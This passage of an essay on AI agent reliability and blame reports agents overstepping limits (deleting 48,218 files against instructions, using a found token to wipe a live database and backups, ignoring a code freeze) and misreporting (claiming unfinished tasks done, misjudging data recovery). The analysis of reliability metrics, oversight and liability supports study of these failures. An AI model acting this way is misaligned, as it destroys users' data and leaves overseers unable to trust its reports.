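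The company had other reasons to prefer this explanation. It sells its agents to customers, as GeekWire points out, and it had set a target for 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding every week. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that somebody deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from an internal document about outages before the meeting to discuss the outages.

In September 2026, other users blamed a developer after Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted his working files. He had told the agent to copy the files it needed, make and test its corrections on the copies, and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that ten such tasks went well. In the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild a test environment containing 614 folders that were pointers to the developer's working files. While clearing it out, the agent followed the pointers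 and deleted 48,218 of those files, in 103 seconds according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The only account is the developer's own, in a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Most of those who replied said he had neglected basic good practice.

Ten successes in a row were not good evidence that the agent was reliable. If every task carried the same risk, an agent that failed 26 percent of the time would still have a 5 percent chance of ten clean runs. The developer could not have predicted from this record that the eleventh task would go wrong. His critics argued more convincingly that a backup on another machine would have saved the files whatever the agent did.

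### Two agents that succeed 90 percent of the time

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a way to measure how much an agent's results vary. They run each task several times and note the share of attempts that succeed, p. The consistency score is the average over all T tasks of (2p − 1)²:

C = (1/T) Σ (2p − 1)²

A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1 to the average, and a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0.

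Suppose two agents each succeed 90 percent of the time. One always fails the same tenth of the tasks and completes the rest, so it scores 1 for consistency. The other has a 90 percent chance of success on every task, so it scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Consistency score | 1 | 0.64 |
| Tasks that succeed five times out of five | 90% | 59% |
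| Tasks that succeed at least once in five | 90% | Over 99.9% |

An operator who knows which tasks the steady agent fails can do those herself and leave it the rest. If she doesn't know, its steadiness helps her little, because her next task may be in the tenth that it fails. Her tasks will also seldom exactly match the ones somebody tested, so she needs to recognise the kind of task that fails, just as the radiologist needed to know about the collarbone. An agent that fails every task also scores 1 for consistency, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate.

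The erratic agent can be the better tool for some jobs. If the operator has a quick and dependable way to check the work, she can run the agent again after a failure, and both attempts will fail only 1 percent of the time. Rerunning the steady agent never helps. Even with the erratic agent, rerunning is useful only if the failed attempt did no harm. If it deleted the database the task depends on, for example, the operator cannot run the task again.

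A consistency score based on a few runs is also likely to be too high. Over five runs, the erratic agent would succeed every time on 59 percent of tasks and look perfectly consistent on them. Its average score would be 0.71 instead of 0.64, and an agent with an even chance on every task would average 0.2 instead of zero.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, including refunds and cancellations. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times. Where they could, the researchers turned off the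 deliberate randomness in a model's answers, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and the load on the provider's servers.

They divide reliability into four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, take similar steps and use similar resources | Average of the three scores |
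| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Success rate after the change ÷ normal success rate (at most 1), averaged over the three |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence, c, matches the outcome, y (1 for success, 0 for failure) | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

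The overall score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide a rare disaster, but the safety score has the same weakness. An agent that does the worst kind of damage in one task out of 100, and otherwise obeys every rule, scores 0.99 on safety.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, even though success rates rose steadily on both. Consistency of results stayed low for all the models. The researchers found no dependable improvement across both sets of tasks for the group that includes the newest models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways.

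Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. For example, an agent might read a file, edit it and run a test, then edit before reading on the next run. It would score 1 for using the same actions but only 0.33 for using them in the same sequence. This variation makes it harder for an operator who has learned what a normal run looks like to notice when a run is going wrong.

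Most models coped well with broken tools and altered data formats. They differed much more when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, though the latest models did somewhat better. This matters because companies often blame failures on how the user wrote the prompt. If an agent succeeds with "cancel my subscription" but fails with "end my plan", as in the researchers' example, the user could not have known which words to choose.

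Rabanser and colleagues think that tests like theirs could have revealed the weakness in Replit's agent before its release. That is plausible if the agent often ignores a code freeze. But if it deletes a database in only one session out of 1,000, running 26 tasks five times each has just a 12 percent chance of revealing the problem. Finding rare, serious failures takes either far more runs or tests built around situations where the agent is likely to break the rule.

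Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measure because current agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and until that changes, two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. Some people object that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. The formula partly supports this objection, since an agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time cannot score below 0.96 for consistency. But a company that runs such an agent 1,000 times a day should still expect about ten failures a day, and if the agent is erratic, they could occur on any task.

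The results come from two sets of tasks and one way of connecting each model to its tools. Another language model judged the safety violations. Coding agents such as Claude Code use different software around the model and may be either more or less consistent. The researchers plan to test them.

### Confidence stated after the job

The "predictability" score rates the agent's confidence, not how well an operator can foresee its failures. The erratic agent would score 0.91 if it reported 90 percent confidence on every task, but those reports would help its operator no more than the image reader's uniform 99.4 percent confidence helped the radiologist.

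Rabanser and colleagues also measured discrimination, how often an agent reports higher confidence for a task it completed than for one it failed. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, with most models, an operator who set aside the tasks with the lowest confidence would have done little better than one who chose at random. A company that wants to argue that its operator should have heeded an agent's low confidence has to show that the agent's confidence helped distinguish success from failure on that kind of task.

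The researchers asked for the confidence rating only after the agent had finished. That is early enough if the agent has drafted a report that somebody will read before using it, but too late if it has already issued a refund or deleted a folder.

They think coding assistants are useful despite being erratic because people review their output. In their view, an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a good assistant but is unacceptable when it works alone. This is reasonable where a reviewer can check the output quickly, as a lawyer can look up a citation. Where quick checks aren't possible, the monitoring experiments give reason to expect less from review.

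An operator can limit the damage from any run of an erratic agent by keeping backups out of the agent's reach and withholding permissions it doesn't need. She can do this without predicting what the agent will do, so it is fairer to blame her for neglecting these precautions than for failing to foresee a bad run.

But the operator has to know what the agent can reach. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent called Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task on 24 April 2026 in a test environment for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, stored on the user's machine. It used the token to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, had not known that the token could delete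 live data. Writing for Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, Abdelwahab explains that Railway's system carried out the command as it would any other with a valid token.

Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a deletion command sent by a program took effect at once. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has since extended the delay to these commands and recovered the data. Some people online put all the blame on Crane for running an agent without learning how his host worked. It is fair to criticise him if he kept no backup elsewhere, but less fair to expect him to guess that a safeguard he could see on the dashboard did not apply to the agent.

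### Answering for an agent without being at fault

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever sets an agent's limits must answer for what it does, even if she could not have foreseen the failure. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles her correspondence at a rate of dozens of messages an hour. The agent would save her no time if she approved every message herself, but she would find some harms too late if she only looked at overall patterns afterwards.

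Baum and colleagues want the operator to exercise control beforehand. She writes an "agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, what it may do, which considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. Suppose the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. Baum and colleagues would ask whether her agenda protected confidentiality well enough and whether she inspected the agent's work as often as the risk required. They would not ask whether she foresaw that message, since she gave up that kind of control when she delegated the work.

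Baum and colleagues call her position "strict moral answerability" and distinguish it from blame. It is strict because, like strict liability offences in criminal law, it doesn't depend on fault. She owes the people affected an explanation, but she is open to blame only if she can show neither that the agent's action was justified nor that her agenda had a gap she could not reasonably have noticed. The theory is therefore closer than it first appears to the ordinary view that blame requires knowledge and control.

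The philosopher David Shoemaker rejects even this, because he thinks people can be answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody has that opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues answer that the opportunity can come earlier. The head of the research group could not have known that this message would go astray, but she knew that confidential papers can leak and could have taken precautions. This seems right as long as the duty is only to explain. Somebody whose manuscript has leaked has a strong claim to hear what precautions she took, and explaining them is a fairly small burden on her. The same argument would be much too weak to justify a fine or a dismissal.

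If the operator wrote a sensible agenda and inspected the results, but the agent did not follow the agenda, the theory also holds the provider answerable for that failure. Baum and colleagues argue that one person's responsibility does not reduce another's, so the operator and the provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm. This works for explanations, because both can give a full one, but not for compensation, which has to be divided. Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay.

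### Users who cannot measure the agent

Applying this theory requires distinguishing a poor agenda from an agent that ignores a good one. The developer who lost 48,218 files had told Claude Code to leave the originals alone. If the agent almost always obeys such an instruction, he was unlucky. If it often disobeys when folders contain pointers, the provider should have fixed that or warned him. One deletion cannot show which is true. Anthropic could find out by repeating the task a few hundred times on a machine with nothing valuable on it, but the developer could hardly do that himself.

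The user may also be unable to explain accurately what happened. Much of what she knows about a run comes from the agent, and Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing a task when they had not. Agents also often apologize after an accident. Replit's called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", but such an apology doesn't record which commands the agent ran or what permissions it had.

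Baum and colleagues accept that for some users the only effective precaution is not to use the agent, and say that if nobody can oversee an agent properly, its deployment should wait. That is sensible advice for a company that wants an agent to manage its live databases, but excessive for William Baude, a University of Chicago law professor who asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, he got them back from Dropbox, an online storage service. Nobody would expect him to measure an agent's failure rate before asking for page numbers, and keeping a spare copy is enough precaution for a task like that.

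An employee may not be able to refuse to use an agent. If her employer tracks how often she uses it and decides what permissions it gets, the employer has set most of the limits. Baum and colleagues confine their account to a single person overseeing agents, and say it would need more work before it covered institutions. Someone who applied it carelessly to Amazon's outage would hold the engineer who started Kiro answerable, even though the company had decided that the engineer needed no second approval. Colleagues may also take "answerable" to mean "guilty", and the duty to explain could then become another moral crumple zone.

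### Reliability profiles for financial agents

A user who cannot test an agent could rely on someone else's tests if she knew exactly what they covered. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026 by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, proposes a standard document for this purpose. Hsu formerly headed the American agency that supervises national banks, and several of the others work with MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks.

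Each profile would claim only that an agent works reliably within stated boundaries. These would cover how much the agent does on its own, where it operates, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. The profile would describe one installed system, including its model version, tools and permissions, because a product that is harmless in a test environment can be dangerous with access to live accounts. It would also include the evidence, minimum performance standards, an expiry date and a list of changes that would void it. An agent that failed a minimum safety standard would not get a profile, no matter how good its average performance was.

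The draft sets out five levels of autonomy, adapted partly from the ones for self-driving cars:

| Level | What the agent does | Who takes over when it cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests only | Nobody has to, since a person does the work |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person |
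| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain | The person, after a handover |
| T4 | Acts without approval inside fixed limits | The system, which goes into a safe state as far as possible |

At T2, the person approving an action must be shown the specific resource it will affect. That rule might have saved the developer's files, if the screen had shown where the 614 folders really led and he had read it. The draft also treats a claim to a certain level as false if the approval records show "reflexive acceptance", so a bank could not claim that its staff supervise an agent if they approve everything within a second. A claim about controls fails if a control is documented but missing from the running system, much like the access controls that Amazon says somebody had misconfigured.

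Such a document would make it easier to assign blame fairly. An operator who had seen an agent's profile and used the agent for something the profile excluded would have had specific warning. If the agent failed within its stated boundaries, an investigator would start with whoever made the claims in the profile. But much depends on who did the testing. At the lowest of three levels of assurance, the bank compiles its own evidence. At the next, it tests the agent in its own environment, and only at the highest does an independent assessor run the tests.

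Profiles may also be hard to keep current. A new model or an additional tool can invalidate one, and staff at some banks are creating thousands of agents. Hsu and colleagues suggest a shared profile for the platform on which staff build them, guaranteeing that no agent there can take certain actions. It would attest to the agents' containment but not to the quality of their work. Profiles might also fill a gap in American banking regulators' April 2026 guidance on managing model risk, which excludes generative and agentic AI.

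### Liability in California and the European Union

Courts will have to decide cases about agents long before such profiles are common. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot use the defence in a civil case that the AI caused it autonomously. This stops a company from treating its agent as an independent wrongdoer, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot.

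The law doesn't make every user liable. A defendant can still argue that she did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was also at fault. A user who is sued after her agent deletes a customer's records gains nothing by saying that the agent acted on its own, but she can say that she had limited its permissions and that a stored token unexpectedly gave it more. Evidence about how the agent behaves over many runs would be relevant to that argument, although the agent's maker is more likely than the user to have it. The law treats developers and users alike, so it doesn't settle how a court should divide fault between them.

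The European Union's new Product Liability Directive puts more of the burden on makers. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts may consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. They can order the maker to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if proving one would be excessively difficult for technical reasons and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

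These rules would help somebody who cannot run an agent hundreds of times to show that it is erratic. But they protect only individuals, and only against certain harms, such as injury, damage to private property and the loss of data not used professionally. The directive would not have compensated Lemkin, Crane or the developer for their lost files, even if they had lived in Europe, because the files were for work. If an agent deletes somebody's family photographs, they can claim against its maker, but a court may reduce their compensation if they were partly at fault. The directive does not specify whether failing to keep a backup counts as fault, so courts will have to decide how much care to expect from an ordinary user.
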